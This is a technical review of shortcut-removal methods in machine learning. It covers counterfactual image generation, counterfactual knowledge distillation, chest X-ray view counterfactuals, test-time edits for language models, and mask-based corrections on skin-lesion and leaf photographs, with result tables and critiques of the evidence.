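In *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021), Sauer and Geiger train a generator that can combine the shape of one digit with the color of another. In the training set of their colored digits, each class has its own color, with a little random variation, and the test colors are random. A second version also gives each class its own background color. A third, Wildlife MNIST, replaces the colors with striped textures for the digits and veined ones for the backgrounds.

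The color varies with a standard deviation of about 0.14 (a variance of 0.02). If the color values run from 0 to 1, similar class colors could occasionally overlap, so the first dataset may be slightly less than perfectly confounded.

The generator has three networks, which produce a mask *m* for the digit's shape, a foreground *f* and a background *b*. A fixed formula combines them into an image:

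$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b$$

During training, all three networks receive the same label and learn to produce images like the training digits. Afterwards, each receives its own randomly drawn label. The resulting image might have the shape of a 3, the color of an 8 and the background of a 5. Ten classes and three networks give 1,000 such combinations, and the training data contain ten of them.

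Nothing in the images and labels forces the shape network to learn shape. Sauer and Geiger demonstrate the problem with a variational autoencoder, a standard generative model that compresses each image into a few numbers. When they trained one on colored digits, changing any of those numbers changed color and shape together, and the model couldn't produce a green 0 if all the training 0s were red. Their own generator can because they built in several pieces of knowledge:

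- An image consists of a shape, a foreground and a background, each of which can vary independently.
- The shape is a mask. Extra loss terms push its values toward 0 or 1 and keep the digit between 10% and 90% of the image.
- Color and texture don't depend on where the strokes are. The foreground and background networks include a layer that cuts their output into patches and shuffles them, so they can't easily store the outline of a digit.
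- The three parts combine by the fixed formula above, which the generator can't alter.

The developers also decide which factor is the core feature, because they label each generated image with the digit given to the shape network. The classifier then trains on both the original and the generated images. These are its test accuracies and those of several alternatives:

| Training | Colored digits | Colored digits and backgrounds | Wildlife MNIST |
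|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original and generated images, no new combinations | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | – | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Original and counterfactual images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The second row serves as a control. Generated images of the usual combinations hardly improve accuracy, so the gain in the last row comes from the new combinations and not from having more images. Adding fewer than 10,000 new images to the 50,000 originals was only marginally better than adding none, and accuracy kept rising as Sauer and Geiger added more.

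The other methods also had outside information. Learning Not to Learn trains a network to avoid features that predict a known shortcut, so someone has to specify that color is the shortcut. For IRM, Sauer and Geiger created environments in which color or texture matched the label only 90% of the time, and the five-environment version added three more environments with some counterexamples. Even with these counterexamples, IRM did worse than training on the counterfactual images.

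A further experiment distinguishes the knowledge needed to separate the factors from the knowledge of which one matters. Sauer and Geiger used their generator to train three classifiers on the digits with colored backgrounds, each using only one factor. They then tested them in environments where the colors matched the label to different degrees:

| Match between colors and label | Shape classifier | Digit-color classifier | Background-color classifier |
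|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.1% | 58.7% | 82.5% |
| 95% | 85.1% | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| 100% | 85.1% | 65.1% | 90.2% |

Only the shape classifier's accuracy is stable, which identifies shape as the core feature, but this comparison needs environments with exceptions. With perfectly confounded data alone, only the last row would be available, and the background-color classifier would look best. A good generator therefore provides candidates, but someone still has to choose between them.

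Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that a known causal structure is a strong assumption. Dividing an image into foreground and background also doesn't make sense for scenes with several objects or for many medical images. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) adds that the method can be computationally demanding and hard to generalize. The criticism about computation applies to the large pretrained image generator used for photographs, which the digit experiments don't need.

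### Generating new colors without naming the shortcut

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Jung, Shim and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar accuracy without telling the generator about shape or color. It uses StarGAN, an image-translation model that learns to change an image of one class to look like another. StarGAN includes a classifier that checks whether the translated image belongs to the new class. On colored digits, this classifier learns to rely on color, so the generator can pass this check by recoloring the digit. Translating a 3 into an 8 therefore produces a 3 in the color of the 8s.

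The digit classifier then trains on the original and the translated image, both with the original label. A contrastive loss also encourages it to represent the two images similarly, so that it keeps only what they share.

Jung and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples in the training data, creating the 0% version by deleting them from the 0.5% version. Their experiment is a direct test of whether reweighting depends on counterexamples. Learning from Failure gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong, and BPA reweights clusters of examples:

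| Share of counterexamples | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | BPA | Translated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 13.2% | 10.1% | 96.2% |
| 0.5% | 39.1% | 66.5% | 54.5% | 95.7% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 96.7% |

With one counterexample in every 200 images, Learning from Failure beats ordinary training by 27 points. Without counterexamples, it gains less than one point and BPA gains nothing, as expected, because reweighting has no counterexamples to use. Translation scores about 96% in all three cases because it creates its own counterexamples.

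Color and shape predict the training labels equally well, so this approach distinguishes them by assuming that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. The assumption holds for these digits because color is much easier to learn than shape. If shape were the easier feature, StarGAN would tend to change the shape and keep the color. The translated images would then have the wrong labels, and training on them would teach the classifier to rely on color.

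### Describing color with separate examples

Color patches can also help train a network to ignore color. Gupta and colleagues use them to find a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to color, and then fine-tune the network to respond less to changes in that direction. Such directions are hard to find under perfect confounding, where every red image is also a 0. The patches avoid this problem because they contain color but no digit.

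The direction still has to come from a network that represents color and shape separately. Gupta and colleagues found that in the network trained on colored digits, the direction for "red" was mixed up with the direction for "red 0". They therefore took the "red" direction from DINO, a large vision model pretrained on many other images, and translated it into the smaller network's activations.

This raised accuracy on digits with inverted colors to 41.8%, compared with 27.0% when the direction came from the biased network. Adding a gradient-based explanation loss raised it to 50.9%, which is well above CDEP's 31.0% but still far below what recoloring makes possible.

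A teacher without bias can still be a poor choice. When Gupta and colleagues replaced DINO with a small network trained on ordinary grayscale digits, accuracy was 23.6%. That network was trained without color, so it couldn't provide a useful direction for color. With a small teacher trained on colored digits with a 5% bias, accuracy was 40.5%, but that teacher's training data contained the counterexamples that the main training set lacked.

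### Colored digits that include counterexamples

Many papers use the name Colored MNIST for the two-class dataset of Arjovsky and colleagues, described earlier, which is not perfectly confounded. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) uses a version with two training environments of 30,000 images each. Color disagrees with the recorded label in 20% of the images in one environment and 10% in the other, which gives about 9,000 counterexamples. In the test environment, color disagrees with the label in 90% of the images.

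A rule that uses only color scores 85% in training and 10% in the test. A rule that identifies every shape correctly scores 75% in both, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. A score of 70% is therefore close to the best possible on this dataset, but would be poor for classifying ten digits with correct labels.

IRM can succeed on Arjovsky and colleagues' dataset because color is more reliable in one environment than in the other. Other methods can give more weight to the dataset's 9,000 counterexamples. Neither approach is possible with Rieger and colleagues' digits, where color and label are perfectly confounded, so success on Arjovsky and colleagues' dataset isn't evidence that a method works under perfect confounding.

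Newer papers continue to use such versions. Pal and colleagues keep the label noise but train on a single source in which color disagrees with the label 10% of the time. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), the training set of 30,000 images has red and green digits in a ratio of 8:2 in one class and 2:8 in the other. All four groups have examples, and about 6,000 images are counterexamples. The datasets compare as follows:

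| Source | Classes | Counterexamples in training | Test colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | 10 | None | Inverted |
| *Counterfactual Generative Networks* | 10 | Few or none | Random |
| Jung and colleagues | 10 | 0% to 5% | Unbiased |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 2 | 20% and 10% in two environments | Mostly reversed |
| Pal and colleagues | 2 | 10% | Mostly reversed |
| *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* | 2 | 20% | Mostly reversed |

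Even when color matches every label in the main training set, another dataset can supply counterexamples. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, set the color equal to the label in training and reversed it in the test. They trained a linear classifier on features extracted from the digits and penalized large weights. Strengthening the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 raised the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by nearly 0.9.

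That is a very large gain for an ordinary penalty on weights, but the features came from models that had already separated color from shape. Hong and colleagues trained one model to recognize the digit class and another to recognize color, both on an additional set of randomly colored digits. Their method also exempts features known to be relevant from most of the penalties, so the classifier could rely on those instead. The randomly colored digits contained the counterexamples that the main training set lacked, and an ordinary classifier could have learned the task directly from them.

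## Experiments with generated counterexamples

Recoloring a digit is easy once someone knows that color is the shortcut. In photographs and medical images, the shortcut may be unknown, and there may be no simple program to change it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) searches for the shortcut by examining the trained classifier. An image generator produces small changes that flip the classifier's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the correct label has changed as well.

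Bender and five co-authors introduced the method in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues. Bender and colleagues extended the method in 2025 and compared it with group DRO and other corrections.

### One face through the loop

The method starts with a classifier, called the student, that already relies on a shortcut. One of the test datasets contains images of celebrity faces labeled as smiling or not smiling, with a copyright tag in the bottom right corner of the image. The tag's opacity ranges from 0 to 1, and in nearly all training images it is above 0.5 if the person is smiling and below 0.5 otherwise.

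Suppose an image shows an unsmiling person and a faint tag. The student labels it correctly, but only because the tag is faint. One round of CFKD then goes as follows:

1. The program picks the other label, "smiling", as its target.
2. The generator alters the image until the student predicts "smiling", while keeping the change small and the image realistic. The easiest way is to make the tag bolder and leave the mouth alone.
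3. The teacher compares the two images. The person still isn't smiling, so the altered image is a "false counterfactual": the student's prediction changed, but the correct label did not.
4. The program adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, "not smiling". The image is a counterexample, and it belongs to the group of unsmiling faces with bold tags, which was small or empty.
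5. Once every training image has gone through these steps, the student trains again on the enlarged dataset.

If the generator had turned up the corners of the mouth instead, the teacher would have judged the result a "true counterfactual". In the text of the 2025 paper, such an image is added to the training data with the new label, but the paper's algorithm adds only false counterfactuals. Delzer and Bender discard true counterfactuals because these usually fall in groups that are already large.

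Retraining changes what the search finds. In Bender and colleagues' examples, the generator altered the tag before retraining and the facial expression afterwards. In microscope images of ovarian follicles, it altered the size of the follicle before retraining and the cells inside it afterwards, which distinguish the two stages of growth.

The same judgments help decide when to stop. Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as true:

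$$\text{ACC}_{\text{feedback}} = \frac{N_{\text{true}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Under perfect confounding, a student that used only the tag would get every validation label right, but its feedback accuracy would be close to zero.

### Results with a few counterexamples

For their main comparison, Bender and colleagues used 1,000 images with a correlation of 0.96 between label and shortcut. The two match in 98% of the images, and the other 20 images are counterexamples. They report average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of label and shortcut value. A student that used only the shortcut would score 50%.

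An average can hide a group on which the model still fails. Delzer and Bender give worst-group accuracy over the same four combinations, so the table uses their figures. Each cell shows the average first and the worst group second:

| Dataset: task, shortcut | Uncorrected | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square: brightness of a small square, brightness of the background | 51.1% / 1.8% | 61.3% / 50.3% | 94.5% / 88.3% |
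| Smiling: facial expression, opacity of the tag | 51.3% / 7.3% | 56.3% / 4.8% | 79.6% / 51.2% |
| Blond: hair color, gender | 72.7% / 38.2% | 73.0% / 39.4% | 79.1% / 52.1% |
| Camelyon17: cancer in tissue, hospital's color cast | 55.3% / 9.2% | 72.6% / 53.9% | 78.7% / 45.9% |
| Follicles: stage of growth, size | 72.5% / 48.1% | 79.2% / 66.7% | 83.9% / 66.7% |

The correlation in the follicle images arose naturally and is weaker, with 272 counterexamples among 1,507 images.

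CFKD outperforms group DRO by a wide margin on Square and Smiling, the two datasets in which a program created the shortcut. Its lead is smaller on the others, and on Camelyon17 its worst-group accuracy is lower than group DRO's. Even on Smiling, the corrected student misclassifies about half the images in its worst group.

Delzer and Bender also tested versions in which only one group was rare. On the Camelyon17 version, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO reached 81.0% average accuracy and 75.6% worst-group accuracy.

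The methods in this comparison had different information. Bender and colleagues point out that the other methods received correct group labels while CFKD received none. But CFKD had a teacher trained on data without the correlation, which is arguably more useful than group labels for 20 counterexamples. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage in Delzer and Bender's study because they applied it to students that had finished ordinary training. Most of these students already classified every training image correctly, so there was little loss left to reduce.

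Their study adds little independent confirmation of the 2025 results. Bender and Delzer co-wrote both papers. On all five datasets, the average accuracies for CFKD and group DRO match those in the 2025 paper to the decimal, so the two papers very probably report the same runs. The later paper adds the worst-group figures, the versions with one rare group and a fuller account of the procedure.

### Results with no counterexamples

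Bender and colleagues also raised the correlation to 1.0 on Square and Smiling, which empties two of the four groups. They report that CFKD remains effective in this setting. The comparison omits deep feature reweighting and the concept-vector method RR-ClArC because neither can run without examples in the empty groups.

The paper presents these results in a graph and gives no accuracies in the text for a correlation of 1.0. It describes CFKD's performance as very stable on Square and relatively stable on Smiling as the correlation rises. If so, accuracy on Square at 1.0 should be close to the 94.5% that CFKD reached at 0.96, while accuracy on Smiling may have fallen more from 79.6%.

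According to Delzer and Bender, the 2023 paper showed that CFKD can reduce a model's bias when the minority groups are empty. They did not repeat that test, and their datasets all contain counterexamples. The evidence for CFKD under perfect confounding therefore comes from one group of researchers, and the 2025 evidence comes from two datasets with artificial shortcuts.

CFKD also improved accuracy when the correlation was zero and there was no imbalance to correct, so something else must have helped. Bender and colleagues suggest that the teacher passed on knowledge about other, unknown confounders. A simpler possibility is that the teacher had learned from more data than the student and was better at the task in general. In either case, some of CFKD's gain at higher correlations may be unrelated to the shortcut the experiment was meant to test.

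### What the teacher supplies

In most of the experiments, the teacher was a second network, called an "oracle". Bender and colleagues trained theirs on an extended dataset without the artificial correlation, and Delzer and Bender trained theirs on data in which all groups were the same size. The oracle's training data contained the counterexamples that the student's data lacked, and the student received that information through the oracle's judgments. The oracle is a reasonable stand-in for a human expert, who can recognize a smile whatever the tag looks like. But a developer who had the oracle's training data could train the classifier on it directly.

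A human teacher has to make many judgments. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 training and validation images, which comes to 4,000 judgments per round. Bender and colleagues consider human teachers impractical for experiments on that scale. But the teacher needs to know only the task, whereas someone who draws a region mask or repaints a tag must already know what the shortcut is.

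Bender and colleagues compared teachers by running one round of CFKD on Square with a correlation of 0.6, where about a fifth of the images are counterexamples. The oracle improved the student most, but a human teacher and a mask-based teacher also helped. This comparison is the best evidence that CFKD doesn't depend on an oracle, although it comes from a simple dataset with many counterexamples.

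The mask-based teacher compares the original image *x* with the altered image *x̃* using a mask *M*, which is 1 at positions that belong to the core feature and −1 everywhere else. It computes

$$\big\langle |x - \tilde{x}|,\, M \big\rangle$$

which is the total change inside the core region minus the total change outside it. A positive result means that the core feature probably changed. If only the background gets brighter, the result is negative, and the altered image keeps its original label.

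This rule can fail when the two regions differ greatly in size. The Square images have 64 × 64 pixels. If the square were eight pixels wide, brightening it by 0.5 would add 64 × 0.5 = 32 to the total, but a barely visible shift of 0.01 across the other 4,032 pixels would subtract about 40. The teacher would treat the square as unchanged and assign the wrong label. The rule also can't work for colored digits, where the shortcut and the core feature share pixels.

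As a control, Bender and colleagues used a random teacher that accepted or rejected each image with equal probability, and the student's performance fell to chance. They conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from having more images. However, random judgments can add wrong labels, which also harm training, so the student would probably perform badly in this control even if the extra images were useful.

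Their DiffAug results are a better comparison. DiffAug generates training images with the same diffusion model as CFKD, but it has no teacher and doesn't search for changes that flip the student's prediction. It raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 54.9% on Square and from 51.3% to 63.1% on Smiling, and had no effect on the other three datasets. Extra images alone therefore explain only a small part of CFKD's gain on Square, but a larger part on Smiling.

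Another useful control would be a teacher that always keeps the original label. If a student uses only the shortcut, almost every change that flips its prediction alters the shortcut, so the original label remains correct. Jung and colleagues' image translation for colored digits worked on this principle and reached about 96% without a teacher. A teacher is needed when the student uses a mixture of features, or in later rounds, when the student has begun to rely on the core feature.

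### What the generator supplies

A teacher can judge only the images that the generator produces. If smiles and bold tags always occur together in the generator's training data, the generator might turn an unsmiling face with a faint tag into a smiling face with a bold one. The teacher would correctly accept this as a true counterfactual, but the training data already has many images of that kind. Bender and colleagues list this swap between majority groups among the failures that their generator is meant to avoid.

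That generator is the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). It uses a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise, and as Delzer and Bender describe it, it has four main parts:

- SCE trains a copy of the student whose output changes more smoothly with the image. This makes it less likely that the search ends at a meaningless change that happens to fool the student.
- It alters the image in small steps toward the target label, passing each step through the diffusion model so that the result still looks like a real image.
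- It restricts each counterfactual to a single feature where possible.
- When it makes several counterfactuals from one image, it blocks the directions of change that it has already used, so that the next one has to alter something else.

Restricting SCE to one feature makes it less likely to change the smile and the tag together. Blocking earlier directions helps when a student relies on more than one shortcut.

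Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with three other generators and measured average group accuracy at a correlation of 0.96:

| Dataset | Uncorrected student | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

On Smiling, CFKD worked as well with ACE as with SCE, but with ACE it had no effect on Square. ACE penalizes the total change in pixel values, which suits a small copyright tag but not a background that fills most of the image. FastDiME produced a large gain on Square and a modest one on Smiling. On Camelyon17, only SCE helped, and two of the generators left the student worse than before. A developer without counterexamples would find it hard to predict which generator suits an unknown shortcut, although low feedback accuracy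 after retraining could be a warning.

#### Whether confounded data can train the generator

Delzer and Bender trained their diffusion model on the same biased data as the student. The shortcut matches the label in 98% of those images, so the generator had a few examples of each rare combination. The main text of the 2025 paper does not describe the generator's training data for the runs at a correlation of 1.0, so it is unclear whether the generator in those runs was trained without any counterexamples.

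Such a generator could plausibly work on these two datasets because the shortcut varies within each class. Even if every smiling face has a tag with an opacity above 0.5, some of those tags have an opacity of 0.6 and others 0.9. The generator can learn from them that a tag can fade without the expression changing. To create a counterexample, it has to continue fading the tag to slightly below 0.5. The tag's position in a corner of the image, well away from the mouth, probably also helps.

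Square is similar. Suppose dark squares always appear on dark backgrounds, and in one image both have a brightness of 0.45. Raising the background's brightness to 0.55 flips the prediction of a student that uses the background, and the new image is only slightly outside the range of the training data.

Colored digits with one fixed color per class are harder, because no two training images show the same digit in different colors. CFKD's success on Square and Smiling at a correlation of 1.0 therefore doesn't show that it would work on these digits.

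The number of classes is a further obstacle. All five CFKD datasets have two classes, so each image has only one counterfactual target class. With ten digits, each image would have nine, and Delzer and Bender warn that generating counterfactuals for every pair of classes could quickly become infeasible.

### Chest X-rays: a generator trained on broader data

A generator can also learn from other images how to vary the shortcut. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a generator trained on 223,414 X-rays from one American hospital and adapts it to NIH-14, a collection from another institution.

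In their experiment on shortcuts, a classifier has to detect pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs. The shortcut is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body: from front to back (AP) or from back to front (PA). Xing and colleagues selected training images so that effusion occurred mostly in PA images. At the strongest setting, which they call a bias of 0.95, the groups had these sizes:

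| | No effusion | Effusion |
|---|---|---|
| **AP view** | 5,053 | 31 |
| **PA view** | 156 | 664 |

A classifier that used only the view would be wrong on 187 of these 5,904 images, or 3.2%.

The generator makes a counterfactual in three steps. It first converts the X-ray into a noise pattern, using the recorded view, sex, age and effusion status. It then changes the view but keeps the other attributes and the noise pattern. Finally, it converts the noise back into an image, which should show the same patient from the other direction. The new image keeps the original's effusion label, because the view does not affect whether the patient has fluid around the lungs.

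The developers specify in advance that the view is irrelevant, instead of having a teacher check the results. The generator has learned what a change of view looks like from a broader set of images that shows each view with and without effusion.

Xing and colleagues added these images to the biased training set and compared the result with two alternatives of the same size. One duplicated images from the small groups, and the other used ordinary changes such as cropping and rotation. They then measured how often a classifier's prediction changed when a generator changed the view of a test image. At a bias of 0.95, the averages over five runs were:

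| Training data | Predictions that changed with the view | AUC on real images | AUC on images with the view changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased images only | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| Small groups duplicated | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.581 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.528 |
| Counterfactual images | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.683 |

Training with counterfactual images nearly removed the dependence on the view. The change rate was 11.5%, not far above the 7.0% from ordinary training without any imposed bias. Duplicating the small groups helped much less, although they contained 187 counterexamples.

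The benefit on real X-rays is much less clear. The AUC rose only from 0.703 to 0.712, and duplication did slightly better. Duplication also left a smaller gap in AUC between the two views, 0.030 versus 0.071. The strongest evidence for the counterfactual images thus comes from tests on other generated images. Xing and colleagues used one generator for training and another for testing, which reduced the risk that a classifier would score well just by adapting to the quirks of one generator.

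Some of the generated images may also have the wrong label, because changing the view seems to sometimes add or remove signs of disease. In a separate evaluation, the generator changed the view successfully in 99.6% of cases, but the predictions of a classifier trained to detect effusion matched the original effusion status in only 72.6% of the altered images. Some of the mismatches are due to the classifier, which also makes mistakes on real X-rays.

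None of these results are for perfectly confounded data. The highest bias that Xing and colleagues tested was 0.95, and every group had at least 31 images. At a bias of 1.0, there would be no counterexamples to duplicate. The generator could still create them, because it learned about the missing combinations from images outside the biased training set.

### Language models: edits at test time

The methods above add counterfactual examples to the training data. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and edits its inputs at prediction time. For each text, an editor writes one version for every value of the shortcut, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the model's predictions on these versions.

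Matton and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a model judges whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and the shortcut is a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, a model decides whether a short biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is the person's gender. A template can replace the opinion exactly. For gender, they used a large language model, Claude Opus, to change names and pronouns. Claude Opus learned to do this from its own training, so it is again a source of outside information.

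The shortcut's strength *p* can range from 0.5, where it carries no information about the label, to 1. In the occupation task, *p* is the share of attorneys who are men and also the share of paralegals who are women. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models at strengths of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95 and then reversed the correlation in the test. The table gives the average AUC for models trained to predict only the label, with equal weights for all edited versions:

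| Task and prediction method | *p* = 0.50 | *p* = 0.75 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, original text | 0.783 | 0.585 | 0.077 |
| Math, average over edits | 0.783 | 0.796 | 0.676 |
| Occupation, original text | 0.950 | 0.837 | 0.378 |
| Occupation, average over edits | 0.951 | 0.886 | 0.945 |

At *p* = 0.95, averaging raises the occupation models to 0.945, matching models trained on balanced data. In math, averaging recovers much of the loss but leaves the models well below the 0.791 of those trained on balanced data.

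Matton and colleagues report no results at *p* = 1, and their theory excludes it by assuming that every shortcut value occurs with each label. The formula behind the method shows why this assumption matters. Let *f*\*(*x*) be the best possible prediction from the relevant content alone, and let *x*<sub>s</sub> be the text edited to have shortcut value *s*. If content and shortcut are independent within each class, a model *M* that has learned the training probabilities exactly satisfies

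$$\operatorname{logit} M(x_s) = \operatorname{logit} f^*(x) + \log\frac{P(s \mid y=1)}{P(s \mid y=0)}$$

where logit *q* = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The last term is the shortcut's influence. With two shortcut values, it is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for one and the negative of that for the other, so it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1.

Consider one text whose content gives label 1 a probability of 0.88, and another whose content gives it 0.12. Averaging over both edited versions with equal weights produces these predictions:

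| Shortcut strength *p* | Content favors label 1 | Content favors label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.999 | 0.504 | 0.496 |
| Limit as *p* approaches 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Below 1, the average still ranks the texts correctly, as Matton and colleagues prove in general. But the texts' averages move closer together as the value approaches 1, so in practice small errors in the model can easily reverse the order. In the limit, the model is certain of label 1 for one version and certain of label 0 for the other, whatever the content. The average is then 0.5 for every text, so it contains no information about the task.

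A real language model might do better than this limit because it has some ability at the task before fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, averaging over edits gave an AUC of 0.609 for math and 0.792 for occupations. Some of that ability might survive fine-tuning on perfectly confounded data, and averaging could then recover it. If none survived, the developer would have to train the model on the edited texts, with labels that match their content.

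## Region shortcuts in photographs of skin lesions, leaves and birds

Decoy digits come with exact masks and a known correlation. With photographs, someone has to find the irrelevant region in each image, and the strength of the correlation depends on how people took and collected the pictures.

### Skin lesions with colored patches

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes photographs of skin lesions for training classifiers to recognize cancer. Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 of them. About half the benign images show a colorful patch next to the lesion, but no malignant image does:

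| | No patch | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | about 9,700 | about 9,700 |
| **Malignant** | 2,282 | 0 |

This is the case with one empty group, malignant lesions next to a patch. A rule that called every unpatched lesion malignant would be wrong on about 9,700 images, or 45% of the collection. But the labels can't teach a network how to classify a malignant lesion next to a patch, and a network that relied on the patch could miss a cancer.

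Nobody had to draw the masks by hand. Rieger and colleagues used a program that divides each image into segments of similar color, then picked out segments whose average color differed substantially from typical Caucasian skin. (The rule would presumably need adjusting for darker skin.) They trained the last layers of a pretrained network and measured the AUC, the probability that the network rates a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one:

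| Training | AUC, unpatched test images | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Dropping the patched images works because the remaining images include both classes and none has a patch, so a model trained on them can't learn to use patches to predict the label. If every benign image had a patch, dropping the patched images would leave only malignant ones, and the model couldn't learn to tell the classes apart. In this dataset, dropping them still discards half the benign examples, which may be why CDEP did slightly better.

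The gradient penalty's poor result is weak evidence against the method. The penalty needs so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use batches of 16 images and a very low learning rate, and could not search widely for better settings.

A network could also use the shortcut without changing its AUC on unpatched images. If it computed a malignancy score from the lesion and then subtracted a fixed amount whenever it detected a patch, it would rank unpatched images the same as without the subtraction. The 0.87 for ordinary training therefore shows that the patches did little to stop the network from learning about lesions, but not that it ignores patches.

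Patched lesions also seem easier to classify for reasons other than the patch itself. With half the benign images patched, the AUC on all images is roughly the midpoint between the AUCs for unpatched and patched ones. For the network trained without patched images, that implies an AUC of about 0.98 on patched images, even though it could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions. Heo and colleagues suggest that one reason is that patched photographs consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale.

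### Accuracy by group, and after removing the patch

Heo and colleagues trained a small network without pretraining on the same collection and measured accuracy in each of the three filled groups. Their worst-group accuracy therefore leaves out malignant lesions with patches. The last column averages the lowest accuracy from each of three runs and gives the standard deviation:

| Method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Worst group |
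|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 55.9% ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | 72.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 58.5% ± 10.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 60.2% ± 7.4 |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 60.9% ± 3.0 |
| Perturbations found by gradient search | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 64.4% ± 4.3 |
| Gradient search and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 67.5% ± 1.1 |

The ERM network classifies 44% of unpatched benign lesions as cancerous, but fewer than 4% of patched ones. Group DRO has thousands of unpatched benign images to upweight, and its accuracy on that group rises by 16.5 points. But its accuracy on patched benign lesions falls by 33 points, and its small lead over ERM on the worst group is well within the variation between runs.

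The best combination of masks and perturbations raises worst-group accuracy by 11.6 points. Much of that gain comes from the network classifying fewer unpatched lesions as cancerous, which also makes it miss more cancers. Average accuracy on the two unpatched groups rises only from 67.8% to 70.0%. A developer could probably get a similar effect by raising the ERM network's threshold for classifying a lesion as malignant. Worst-group accuracy also counts false positives and missed cancers equally, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

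Heo and colleagues then tested three of the mask-trained networks more directly by painting over the patches on benign images in a color resembling the surrounding skin. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with perturbations found by gradient search, which is about the accuracy on benign lesions that never had a patch. It fell from 98.5% to 81.6% for the network trained with interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for the one trained with interval bounds plus a gradient penalty. The standard deviations after painting are between 9.5 and 17 points, so the ranking is uncertain, but all three networks apparently still used patches as evidence that a lesion was benign.

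This may be because all the masks are on benign images. Only those images have patches, so every perturbed copy keeps the label "benign", and training never includes a malignant lesion with a patch. Filling that group would require pasting patches onto malignant images, which takes little more than the existing masks.

Friedrich and colleagues tested six correction methods on a related dataset, ISIC19, and none improved accuracy. A network trained the ordinary way scored 88.4% on the test, and the corrected networks scored between 80.3% and 88.4%. A penalty on Grad-CAM heatmaps reduced the patch's Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to 0.9% without changing accuracy. However, overall accuracy is a poor measure when most lesions are benign. In Rieger and colleagues' collection, calling every lesion benign would give an accuracy of 89.5%.

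### Leaves on a blank background

Heo and colleagues also tested photographs of plant leaves, about half of them infected with Cercospora leaf spot, which causes dark spots. They report that an earlier study by Schramowski and colleagues found that networks used the nutrient solution behind the leaf to predict disease. The solution's appearance varies continuously, so there are no patched and unpatched images to count, and it is hard to say how close the data come to perfect confounding.

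The masks mark everything except the leaf. For the test, Heo and colleagues replaced the background of each image with the average color of the training images. Their groups are the two labels, healthy and infected:

| Method | Average | Worst label |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3% | 54.8% |
| Group DRO | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.4% | 68.2% |
| CDEP | 67.9% | 54.2% |
| Random noise in the background | 76.3% | 64.5% |
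| Perturbations found by gradient search | 79.8% | 78.5% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 81.7% | 80.1% |

Testing on a blank background shows how well a network can classify a leaf without the shortcut, but not what it would do with a misleading background, such as a healthy leaf in front of a solution that usually accompanies infected ones. A network could do well on this test and still rely on the background whenever there is one. The test may also put ERM at an unfair disadvantage, because ERM was not trained on flat backgrounds, while the perturbation methods were trained on altered ones.

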